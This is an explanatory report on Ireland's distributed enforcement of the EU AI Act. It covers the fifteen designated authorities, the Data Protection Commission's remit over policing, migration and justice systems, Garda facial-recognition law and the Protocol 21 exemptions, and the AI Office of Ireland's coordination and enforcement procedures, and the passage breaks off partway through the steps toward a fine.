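# Ireland's distributed enforcement of the EU AI Act and the role of the Data Protection Commission

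## How Ireland divided enforcement of the AI Act among its regulators

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, as an EU regulation, binds companies and public bodies in Ireland without an Irish law to repeat its rules. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, but each member state has to appoint its own authorities to enforce most of the other rules.

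Ireland divided enforcement of the AI Act among fifteen existing authorities. They include the Central Bank, the regulator of medical devices, the health service, two government ministers and the Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises how organisations in Ireland handle personal data. The government calls this a distributed model. The Oireachtas (the Irish parliament) passed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (the 2026 Act), which creates the AI Office of Ireland to coordinate the authorities and sets out how they investigate and impose fines.

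### What the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act imposes no duties for most AI systems, such as spam filters. For the others, the duties grow with the risk. Article 5 bans some practices outright. The original text banned eight, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, inferring people's emotions in workplaces or education institutions, and (with exceptions) real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places.

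High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and an AI safety component in a product they cover, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, is high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system is high-risk because of its use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and healthcare, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has to assess its risks, govern its data, write technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Article 50 adds transparency duties to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with a machine and to mark AI-generated images, audio and text.

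The EU revised the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below follow its final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), and the timeline that Lynch and Davis (2026) compiled for members of the Oireachtas in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans |
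| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for naming national authorities; rules on general-purpose AI models; most penalty provisions |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
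| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The Annex III duties were originally due in August 2026, so the delay is sixteen months. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer (the organisation that uses it) must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Much of the DPC's remit covers public authorities, so a policing system in service in late 2027 could run for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply to it.

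### What Article 70 left to Ireland

Article 70 gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to name its national competent authorities, which must include at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems comply with the Act and intervenes when they do not. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that certify certain high-risk systems before sale. Each state must also designate a single point of contact for the Commission, the other member states and the public. It must give its authorities adequate money, infrastructure and permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks.

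Each member state decides how many authorities to name. Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA, which is both a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, and which Lynch and Davis describe as the first of its kind in the EU. But the Act limits the choice. By default, Article 74 assigns Annex I products to the authorities that already supervise them, and financial firms to the financial supervisor. It reserves a set of uses in policing, migration, justice and elections (the Article 74(8) areas) for the data protection authority or a body under equivalent conditions. Ireland followed all of these assignments. That left it to decide who would oversee the bans, the transparency duties and the rest of Annex III, which took the longest to settle.

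### From consultation to legal designation

The enterprise department opened a public consultation on 21 May 2024 and asked how Ireland should organise its competent authorities. It later published the submissions and a summary of them.

The government first named authorities that protect fundamental rights, rather than enforcers of the Act. Article 77 required member states to identify these authorities by 2 November 2024. Ireland listed nine that autumn, as the Law Society Gazette reported in *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act*: the DPC, the electoral commission, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, and the ombudsmen for the general public, for children and for the defence forces. Article 77 lets them obtain documents about high-risk systems when their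 mandates require it, but gives them no power to fine anyone. Since the Omnibus, they go through the relevant market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary.

On 4 March 2025, the government approved the distributed model and an initial list of eight bodies to enforce the Act. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ministers Burke and Smyth welcome government approval of roadmap* (2025) lists six regulators that already supervised Annex I products, plus the Central Bank and the DPC. The cabinet decision did not give these bodies any powers, and the list did not show which body would enforce which part of the Act.

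That omission left the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, with nowhere to file a complaint about TikTok. ICCL had acquired material which, it argued, showed that TikTok's recommender systems significantly harm children and so trigger two of the bans, those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. It wanted to file the complaint on 2 August 2025, when the penalties for breaching the bans took effect, but the state had not named an authority competent to receive it. On 3 July, ICCL senior fellow Kris Shrishak wrote to the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, asking him to name the responsible authorities quickly and give them the resources to act. ICCL published the letter as *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions* (Shrishak, 2025).

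Later that month, the government agreed on five more market surveillance authorities, and on 25 July Burke signed Statutory Instrument (S.I.) No. 366 of 2025, the *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025). It is hard to tell whether the letter sped up either step, since the EU deadline was only a week away by then.

S.I. 366 was the first of these documents to give any body an enforcement role in law. It makes the Central Bank the market surveillance authority under Article 74(6) and the DPC the authority under Article 74(8). A schedule assigns each category of Annex I products to the regulator already responsible for it. The instrument also designates four notifying authorities and makes the enterprise minister the single point of contact. It does not mention Article 5, so on 2 August 2025 ICCL could have written to the single point of contact, but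 no Irish authority yet had an express mandate to act on a complaint about TikTok.

On 16 September 2025 Burke "confirmed the designation" of fifteen competent authorities, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025), which counted Ireland among the first six member states to reach that point. Euronews (2025) reported the government's view that Ireland was one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules. *Ready, Set, Regulate* (2025), a legal briefing from Technology's Legal Edge, dated the designation of seven additional bodies to the same day.

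In law, however, S.I. 366 covered only ten of the fifteen authorities: the original eight and two ministers. The other five were Coimisiún na Meán, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Health Service Executive (HSE), the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. The instrument that would designate them was still in draft in February 2026, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the outline for the 2026 Act. Around the same time, five months after announcing that it was ready, Ireland commented on the Omnibus. It suggested that governments reconsider a German idea to allow more time for settling national supervisory structures, or a pause before the Commission could open infringement proceedings (Council of the European Union, 2026).

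The delay mattered in practice because section 2 of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) gives the new enforcement powers only to bodies designated under S.I. 366. Nearly all of the 2026 Act came into operation on 31 July 2026, under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026). The Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the list of authorities changed only after that. S.I. No. 405 of 2026 made the change, and its notice, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), refers only to "further bodies". These are very likely the five from the General Scheme, which would have waited about a year between the government's agreement and their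 legal role. The ban on inferring emotions at work, which the department intended the Workplace Relations Commission to enforce, was in force throughout that period.

### Who supervises what

The product remits below come from the schedule to S.I. 366, as described in the General Scheme and the law firm Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*. Entries marked "General Scheme" in the last column come from the department's February 2026 plan. S.I. 405 is the authoritative instrument for those entries, and its wording may differ.

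| Authority | Remit under the AI Act | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Authority | Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres; workplace protective equipment; non-domestic gas appliances | S.I. 366 |
| Competition and Consumer Protection Commission | Toys; consumer protective equipment; domestic gas appliances | S.I. 366 |
| Health Products Regulatory Authority | Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics | S.I. 366 |
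| Commission for Communications Regulation | Radio equipment; digital infrastructure | S.I. 366; General Scheme for digital infrastructure |
| Marine Survey Office | Recreational craft and personal watercraft | S.I. 366 |
| Commission for Railway Regulation | Cableway installations | S.I. 366 |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Financial services that it regulates, including the bans there | S.I. 366; General Scheme for the bans |
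| Data Protection Commission | Article 74(8) areas; certain bans and certain parts of Annex III | S.I. 366; General Scheme for the rest |
| Coimisiún na Meán | Transparency duties and certain bans, for online platforms and broadcasters | General Scheme |
| Workplace Relations Commission | Employment; the ban on inferring emotions at work | General Scheme |
| Health Service Executive | Essential public health services and emergency triage | General Scheme |
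| Commission for Regulation of Utilities | Supply of water, gas, heating and electricity | General Scheme |
| National Transport Authority | Road traffic | General Scheme |

Ireland has thirteen market surveillance authorities. The ministers for enterprise and for transport, both notifying authorities, bring the total number of authorities to fifteen. The AI Office of Ireland has since replaced the enterprise minister as the single point of contact.

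Bird & Bird describe the railway regulator's remit as railway products, but the EU law behind its entry in the 2025 schedule concerns cableways. The schedule also assigned machinery to the Health and Safety Authority. The Omnibus has since deleted machinery from the part of Annex I which that entry cites, so the entry refers to a point that no longer exists.

The allocation also has gaps. No row names education, the third area in Annex III, although the DPC's "certain parts" may be meant to cover it. The Workplace Relations Commission enforces the existing ban on emotion inference at work, but no regulator is named for the same ban in schools and colleges. Eligibility for welfare benefits, which Annex III lists among essential services, has no obvious regulator either. Article 50 is listed only for Coimisiún na Meán, covering platforms and broadcasters, so it is unclear who would oversee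 an ordinary retailer's chatbot.

The Annex III gaps can be left until December 2027 without much harm. The gaps affecting bans and transparency duties are more pressing, because those are the rules a market surveillance authority can enforce today. Under the department's plan, ICCL's complaint about TikTok would now most naturally go to Coimisiún na Meán, but the plan gives it "certain parts" of the bans for online platforms without specifying which.

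### The case for spreading the work, and the case against

The government's main argument for the distributed model is that existing regulators already have the relevant expertise. For example, a company that makes medical devices with an AI component already answers to the Health Products Regulatory Authority, and a new AI agency would have to acquire or borrow that authority's knowledge of such devices. When the government approved the model in March 2025, Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, added that relying on established authorities would make compliance easier for businesses. By September the department had adopted the principle that any new regulatory function must match an existing policy remit and fit inside an existing regulatory structure.

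This argument is persuasive for products, where it is also the AI Act's default approach. It is weaker for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The Workplace Relations Commission knows employment law, for example, but it is unclear whether it can test a model that ranks job applicants. To avoid gaps between sectors, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment proposed giving every authority the full set of powers from EU market surveillance law, including unannounced inspections, test purchases under a cover identity and product recalls. Some of the thirteen authorities have used such powers on products before, but much of this work looks new for those whose remit comes only from Annex III.

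A firm may also answer to more than one regulator. Under the department's plan, a bank that uses one AI system to score loan applicants and another to sift job applications would answer to the Central Bank for the first and the Workplace Relations Commission for the second. The DPC would supervise the personal data in both. Gas appliances and protective equipment are similarly divided, with the consumer regulator covering products for the home and the Health and Safety Authority covering those for the workplace.

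Thirteen authorities can also interpret the same provision differently. In the Omnibus, EU legislators called on the Commission and national authorities to prevent "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". Some divergence in Ireland is deliberate, because the General Scheme kept the Central Bank on its own sanctions procedure while the other authorities would share one. The AI Office of Ireland exists largely to keep enforcement otherwise consistent. A single agency like Spain's would have less divergence to manage and would give people one place to complain, but it would still have to work with the sectoral regulators that know the products.

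Critics have had little official analysis to respond to. Lynch and Davis, writing on 23 June 2026, found no public regulatory impact analysis for the bill. A parliamentary committee held hearings on four days between February and May but had still not reported on the eve of the bill's first full debate in the Dáil, the lower house. The bill became law four weeks later. The Irish Times (2026) ran an editorial on 10 August under a headline about Ireland "spreading the burden widely".

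The government has done least to answer the objection that the authorities lack resources. Shrishak complained in July 2025 that they did not have enough to do the job. Article 70 requires adequate staff and money for every authority, which is harder to provide for thirteen market surveillance authorities than for one. Few people understand both machine learning and a field such as utility regulation. The department's remedy is for the AI Office to give the other authorities access to central technical expertise, and Lynch and Davis suggest that Ireland may intend to meet the staffing requirement this way. However, Article 70 requires personnel "permanently available" to the authorities themselves, and a shared pool of experts may not satisfy that if several regulators need them at the same time.

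## The areas assigned to the Data Protection Commission

S.I. 366 assigns the Article 74(8) areas to the DPC. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, these areas cover all of points 6, 7 and 8 of Annex III but only part of point 1 (biometrics).

| Annex III point | Systems it lists | Share under Article 74(8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote biometric identification; sorting people by sensitive characteristics; emotion recognition | Only for law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy |
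| 6. Law enforcement | Tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim; lie detectors; tools that evaluate evidence; profiling during investigations | All |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Lie detectors; risk assessment of people who enter the country; help with deciding asylum, visa and residence applications; identification of people, apart from checks on travel documents | All |
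| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Tools that help judges to research facts and law or apply the law to a case; systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote | All |

Remote biometric identification means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a reference database. Using face recognition to unlock a phone does not count, because the phone only confirms that one person is who they claim to be. Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its intended purpose than on who owns it, so a payroll program does not become high-risk just because the police use it.

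### Why these areas need an independent authority

Under Article 74(8), member states can designate the authority that already supervises data protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors. They can instead designate another body that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of that directive. Such a body takes no instructions from anyone and has its own staff and budget. Its members serve for at least four years, and the state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the post.

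These conditions probably exist because the user of the system is usually the state. Ireland can leave recreational craft to the Marine Survey Office, which S.I. 366 defines as part of the Department of Transport, because the firms it inspects are mostly private. An office inside the Department of Justice could hardly investigate the police in the same way.

The paragraph also bars market surveillance from affecting judges' independence or interfering with their judicial work. Without that limit, an authority that checked how a judge used a legal research tool could end up reviewing the judgment. The DPC can therefore examine the tool's documentation and testing, but it cannot ask a judge to justify relying on its output in a particular case.

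Ireland did not have to choose the DPC, but in July 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, urged governments to have those authorities supervise the Article 74(8) areas. It also asked governments to consider them for the rest of Annex III, except where the Act assigns a sector elsewhere, and to make them the single point of contact. The law firm McCann FitzGerald described these recommendations, issued as Statement 3/2024, in *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*. Ireland followed the advice on Article 74(8) but not on the single point of contact.

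The EDPB was recommending its own members, and its statement was not binding. It argued that they have "experience and expertise in dealing with the impact of AI on fundamental rights", as quoted in Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*. That is true for facial recognition. Several authorities have sanctioned Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, according to a briefing for members of the Oireachtas, *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill* (McLaughlin, 2025). The argument is weaker for election chatbots or software that summarises case law.

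### Three sets of powers

As a market surveillance authority, the DPC supervises AI systems, whether or not they process personal data. It can question the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Article 74 entitles it to the provider's technical documentation and training data, and to the source code if documents and tests have not shown whether a high-risk system complies. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the DPC, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

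The AI Act also gives the DPC two functions for police and migration systems that no other Irish authority has. Under Article 49, these systems are registered in a closed section of the EU's database of high-risk AI, which only the European Commission and the Article 74(8) authorities, in Ireland the DPC, can consult. Under Article 43, the DPC assesses biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities when they need an outside assessment before going into service, so it could later have to investigate a system it had approved.

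The DPC's role as a fundamental rights body under Article 77 is narrower, because its requests for documents must go through the market surveillance authority for the system. If the documents do not show whether somebody has infringed fundamental rights, the DPC can ask that authority to organise a technical test. The Oireachtas' 2026 Act has a separate section on this procedure.

This role is mainly useful outside the Article 74(8) areas. For example, the DPC would go through the Workplace Relations Commission to examine software that ranks job applicants. In policing, the DPC already holds stronger powers, and other bodies, such as the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, would need its help to obtain documents about a police system.

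The DPC's oldest powers come from data protection law. They apply to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, and to processors, which handle the data for them. The DPC can demand information from both, inspect their premises and order them to change or stop the processing. The GDPR covers most organisations. Part 5 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which transposes the Law Enforcement Directive, covers the Garda Síochána, the national police, when it processes data for policing. Among other things, the force must collect data for specified purposes, collect no more than it needs and keep it accurate.

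The DPC can use these data protection powers today, whereas the high-risk duties in its areas start in December 2027. But the powers do not cover a software company that sells a system to the Garda Síochána and never handles the data. Only the AI Act lets the DPC question that company about how it built the system.

### A shop, an asylum claim and an election

A supermarket that scans customers' faces to spot known shoplifters is using remote biometric identification, so its system is high-risk. Article 74(8) does not cover it, because the AI Act defines law enforcement as work done by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, and the shop is protecting its own stock. Article 74(8) would apply if gardaí had the shop run the system for them. S.I. 366 designates no authority for the supermarket's own use. Commercial biometrics may be among the "certain parts" of Annex III that the enterprise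 department planned to give the DPC, but that depends on the wording of S.I. 405. Either way, the DPC is responsible under the GDPR, which prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies.

The DPC is more clearly the market surveillance authority for a tool that helps officials assess asylum claims, because point 7 lists such tools, including those that assess the reliability of an applicant's evidence. The tool does not have to use biometrics. The GDPR, not the police rules, would normally govern the applicant's data. If a judge used a similar tool to review a refusal, it would come under point 8, and the DPC could not interfere with the judge's decision.

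A chatbot intended to persuade people how to vote is also the DPC's responsibility, under point 8. Ireland has an electoral commission, but under the AI Act it is only a fundamental rights body. A video platform's recommender system that happens to favour one party is not covered unless its provider intends it to influence the vote. Point 8 also excludes software that plans canvassing routes, because voters never see its output.

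Coimisiún na Meán may share responsibility for the election case if the chatbot runs on an online platform. If the same company built the chatbot and its underlying general-purpose model, Article 75 may also give a role to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

### Garda facial recognition

The DPC is also responsible for facial recognition that gardaí run on recorded footage, because it is a biometric system used for law enforcement. Point 6 would also cover the system if it profiled suspects. It is harder to determine which of the AI Act's rules apply, because the Irish legislation does not use the Act's terms.

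The Department of Justice published its first outline of a law on Garda use of facial recognition in December 2023. The DPC told a parliamentary committee that the outline offered "little clarity as to what is intended", according to Biometric Update's *Report released by Justice Committee on An Garda Siochana facial recognition bill*. The DPC was also concerned that gardaí could search existing public databases of faces without safeguards. The government's AI Advisory Council wanted independent experts to test the tools in Irish policing conditions before anyone bought or deployed them, according to the Law Society Gazette's *FRT use in policing 'high-risk'*.

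The outline dealt with "biometric identification", which the AI Act defines, but the Bill that followed in December 2025 authorised "biometric analysis", a term the AI Act does not define. The Bill became law on 16 July 2026 as the *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2026), and its provisions take effect on dates that the justice minister sets by order.

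The Garda Act lets gardaí use software to recognise and categorise human features in material they obtained during an investigation. They can look for every appearance of an unknown person, or locate a known one. In domestic cases they may search for missing people, threats to state security, and suspects or victims of offences that carry at least five years in prison. A member of Garda personnel must review the results before the force relies on them. The Garda Commissioner must keep a list of searches and consult the DPC on a code of practice, which both houses of parliament must approve. A designated judge reviews the system's operation and reports at least once a year, but gardaí do not need a judge's permission for an individual search.

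The Act allows analysis only "other than in real time" but sets no minimum delay, so it is unclear how soon after recording a search stops being live. A parliamentary committee had recommended a minimum delay, as McLaughlin (2025) notes in a later digest of the Bill, also titled *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*. A code of practice could add one.

The Act excludes biometric identification, which it defines as a comparison with a database of "named individuals". The justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, told the Seanad, the upper house, that analysis merely filters or sorts information to speed up an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. The government plans a separate law for live and retrospective identification. In December 2025, the Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government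 approval to publish legislation* announced approval to draft it.

Critics reject the distinction. Costello and Cronin's *Garda AI bill lacks legal clarity and threatens fundamental rights* points out that the AI Act's definition also mentions a database but does not require the people in it to be named. The Gist's *Humpty Dumpty's Wall of Biometric Bamboozlement* argues that matching one picture of a face to another is already identification under EU law. The newsletter quotes O'Callaghan as telling senators that the distinction would hold "irrespective of what the AI Act says".

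An Irish definition cannot change the meaning of an EU regulation, so the DPC would have to apply the AI Act's own terms. Searching hours of CCTV for a known suspect's face looks very much like remote biometric identification. It is less clear whether grouping images of an unidentified person counts, because the software may not establish who the person is. McLaughlin thought the Bill too vague to classify the technology with confidence. She noted that Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence decisions. The exemption would be hard to claim for a tool that finds suspects, and it is never available for systems that profile people.

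### Recital 40 and Protocol 21

The critics' main complaint is that the Garda Act leaves out the authorisation that Article 26(10) of the AI Act requires for identification on recorded footage. But recital 40 lists Article 26(10) among the rules that do not always bind Ireland.

The exemption comes from Protocol 21 to the EU treaties, which lets Ireland choose whether to opt into EU laws on freedom, security and justice, as the IIEA's *Protocol 21 15 Years On* explains. Article 6a of the protocol extends this to some data protection rules for police and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Recital 40* lists the AI Act provisions that the exemption covers.

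| AI Act rule | What it requires | What recital 40 exempts |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | No predictions that someone will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits | The use of such systems |
| Article 5(1)(g) | No biometric sorting of people to infer race, political opinions and similar traits | Use in police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters |
| Article 5(1)(h) | No live remote biometric identification by police in public places, with three exceptions | The whole rule |
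| Article 5(2) to (6) | Conditions for those exceptions, such as authorisation and a fundamental rights assessment | The whole rule |
| Article 26(10) | Authorisation by a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours for identification on recorded footage, except to identify a suspect initially; no untargeted searches; annual reports to the regulators | The whole rule |

In every row, the exemption covers only the state's processing of personal data in police cooperation or judicial cooperation in criminal matters, and only where Ireland is not bound by EU cooperation rules that require compliance with these provisions. If Ireland has joined an EU policing scheme that requires compliance, gardaí must follow the AI Act rules when they work under that scheme.

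Prüm II, the EU regulation on exchanging police data, shows how this could work. In April 2022 the Dáil debated opting into it (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2022), and McLaughlin writes that it now requires Ireland to set up a national database of facial images. If gardaí ran a search under Prüm II, Article 26(10) would probably apply. The exemption is most plausible in a purely Irish burglary investigation, which involves no such scheme.

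The same condition matters for a late addition to the Garda Act. The Seanad added cooperation with foreign police as a purpose of biometric analysis, for any criminal offence, however minor. The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat* warns that forces elsewhere in the EU could send footage to Ireland to avoid asking their own judges. The risk is real but probably narrower. If the request came under an EU scheme that binds Ireland, the exemption would no longer apply. It could still apply if the two forces cooperated outside such a scheme, although gardaí may only analyse material they obtained in the course of the relevant investigation.

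O'Callaghan holds that there is no exemption. In February 2025 he told the Dáil that Protocol 21 "does not arise", because it applies only to laws based on the treaty title on freedom, security and justice, and the AI Act has a different legal basis. This fairly describes the ordinary opt-out but does not address Article 6a, which concerns rules based on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the data protection article and one of the AI Act's two legal bases. Recital 40 has no binding force of its own, but the protocol does, so the recital is probably the better guide.

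*Ireland's AI Act Exemptions*, by the law firm William Fry, by contrast overstates the exemptions. It concludes that Irish authorities can regulate biometric AI in criminal investigations without EU-level restrictions, which overlooks both the condition and the rest of the AI Act.

Ireland does not appear to have opted into the exempted rules since. O'Callaghan's view is that there is nothing to opt into, and under Article 6a the exemption shrinks whenever Ireland joins another cooperation scheme that requires compliance. The government has decided to keep Protocol 21 and continue deciding case by case whether to opt in, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister O'Callaghan secures government approval for the findings of the review*. Ireland can also adopt equivalent rules voluntarily. The Law Enforcement Directive contains a similar recital, but the Oireachtas transposed the directive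 anyway. The government has promised that the purposes for which its next law allows live identification will comply with Article 5.

Where the exemption applies, the DPC cannot find gardaí in breach of the AI Act for searching recorded footage without authorisation, and it does not receive the annual reports. It keeps most of its other powers, and data protection law still applies. From December 2027, providers of police systems will have to give the DPC evidence of risk management and data quality, and the Garda Síochána will have to ensure human oversight and assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights.

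Several bans also still apply in Ireland. Recital 40 does not mention the ban on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, so that ban applies to gardaí too. For crime prediction and biometric categorisation, the recital exempts only use, so companies still may not sell the banned systems in Ireland, even to the police. However, Article 74(8) covers high-risk systems, not the bans, so the DPC's power to enforce the bans depends on S.I. 405.

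If O'Callaghan is right, the DPC will also enforce Article 26(10) from December 2027 and will have to decide whether biometric analysis counts as identification. But his answer to the Dáil cannot change a treaty protocol. If the DPC ordered the Garda Síochána to obtain authorisation for its searches, the force could still rely on the exemption, and the courts would have to settle the matter.

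## How the AI Office of Ireland coordinates and how the regulators enforce

Under the 2026 Act, a dispute between the DPC and the Garda Síochána would begin with a notice from a DPC inspector and could end in the High Court. The AI Office of Ireland has only a small role in this process.

### The AI Office of Ireland

The government published the General Scheme on 4 February 2026 and the Bill on 19 June. The Bill became law on 21 July, and the Office came into being on 31 July under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026).

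Under section 9 of the Irish Act, the Office is responsible for coordinating the authorities so that they apply the EU AI Act consistently. The Office helps them share information and investigate jointly, and gives them access to technical and legal experts. It also promotes AI innovation and literacy. It must run a forum for the authorities and keep a register of banned practices in Ireland, serious incidents that providers report, and high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

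The Act gives the Office no inspectors and no power to order an authority to open a case or to decide which of two authorities should take one. This fits the distributed model but leaves a legal question unresolved. Lynch and Davis note that Article 70(2) of the AI Act requires each state's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. Section 42 makes the Office the single point of contact but not a market surveillance authority.

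The enterprise minister can direct the Office in writing to comply with government policy on AI, and must lay the direction before both houses of parliament. Under Section 11, the minister cannot issue directions on coordination (including of investigations), information sharing, access to experts or anything to do with adjudicating fines. The minister can still issue them on promoting innovation, the register, the testing schemes described below and the first sorting of complaints.

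The minister has other ways to influence the Office. He sets its funding each year with the consent of the public expenditure minister, approves its staff numbers and appoints its seven-member board. The Act let him choose the first board and the first chief executive without an open competition, but later board members must come from a list that the Public Appointments Service recommends. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the minister the final say on dismissing the chief executive. The Act leaves that decision to the board, so the Office is more independent in this respect than the memorandum suggests. Outsiders will find the Office hard to scrutinise, because freedom of information law covers only records of its general administration.

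None of these ministerial powers extends to the DPC, which Article 74(8) requires to be independent.

### Testing under supervision

The Office may set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under supervision before putting them on the market. Under the General Scheme, the Office would have issued its own guidelines and procedures for a sandbox. The Act instead lets the minister make regulations on who may take part and how the sandbox runs. Lynch and Davis point out that it also omits the General Scheme's provision on priority access for small companies, but the EU AI Act requires such access anyway.

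If a sandbox involves personal data or otherwise falls within the DPC's remit, section 47 requires the Office to include the DPC in supervising the data protection aspects. The DPC's involvement matters because a sandbox can reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, such as old case files. The section does not expressly give the DPC a veto over who takes part in the sandbox.

The DPC has more control over tests outside a sandbox. A company that wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions has to apply to the market surveillance authority, which is the DPC for asylum and policing tools. The test can last up to six months and be extended once. If the DPC refuses, the company can ask for an independent review, but the reviewer can only recommend that the DPC reconsider.

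The DPC can also allow a high-risk system into service before it has passed the usual conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In an emergency, the police may start using the system before asking the DPC for permission. If the DPC then refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. An arrest or search already made because of that output would seem hard to undo fully.

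### Where a complaint goes

When ICCL wanted to complain about TikTok in August 2025, it had no competent authority to complain to. Section 61 of the 2026 Act largely solves that problem by letting anyone complain to the AI Office or directly to a market surveillance authority. The Office makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint to the right authority, or to the European AI Office if the complaint concerns a system under Article 75. The Office has to tell the complainant where it sent the complaint.

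After that, the complainant has few rights. The authority can dismiss a complaint that is trivial or vexatious, send it to another authority, act on it or take no further action. Section 61 sets no deadline and does not require the authority to report the outcome. Two authorities could also pass a complaint back and forth, because the section does not prevent it and the Office cannot impose a decision on them.

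Co-operation agreements are the Act's main tool for avoiding that. Under section 63, two authorities can agree in writing to share information and to let one stand back when the other is already dealing with a matter. For example, the DPC and the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) could agree that the WRC leads on software that ranks job applicants. The parties must publish the agreement, but an action that breaches it is still valid.

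An authority may also sign such an agreement with certain other bodies, including the Garda Síochána. The DPC might reasonably want to exchange information with gardaí about criminal misuse of AI. But every agreement must include a clause on standing back, and the DPC supervises the Garda Síochána's own systems. Standing back from a complaint about one of those systems because gardaí were looking into it themselves would defeat the purpose of having an independent authority.

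### Inspections and notices

Each authority appoints its own inspectors, called authorised officers in the Act. They can enter premises, using reasonable force if necessary, where they reasonably suspect they will find a system their authority supervises or records about it. They can copy data and code, demand passwords and take samples for testing. They need the occupier's consent or a District Court warrant to enter a home. They may bring a garda with them.

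An inspector who reasonably suspects an infringement will usually issue a contravention notice under section 71. These notices cover breaches of the main duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers, and of the transparency duties in Article 50. The inspector can order the recipient to remedy the infringement, keep the system off the market or withdraw it. The recipient has 14 working days to appeal to the District Court. The notice takes effect when that period ends or, if the recipient appeals, when the court confirms it.

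A prohibition notice under section 72 is faster and can take effect as soon as the recipient gets it. An inspector can serve one if somebody has breached an Article 5 ban, or if a system endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The recipient has seven working days to appeal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. If the recipient defies the notice, the authority can take steps to enforce it and ask the High Court for an order.

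The second ground for a prohibition notice does not mention a breach of the AI Act. The DPC may therefore be able to stop a dangerous policing or migration system before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, though a court might read the section more narrowly.

The Act also lets inspectors seize and destroy products that present a risk. These powers suit physical products, such as unsafe toys, better than software running on a server abroad.

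### How a fine comes about

A notice can stop an infringement, but it does not punish one. For a fine, the case has to pass through several hands:

1. An inspector serves a notice of suspected non-compliance, which sets out the grounds and the information behind them. The recipient can reply, and the authority may publish the notice.
2. If the inspector still thinks there was an infringement, he or she can refer the case for adjudication by writing to the AI Office. The authority has to consent.
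3. The Office assigns the next available adjudicator on a numbered register, so it cannot pick one to suit the case.
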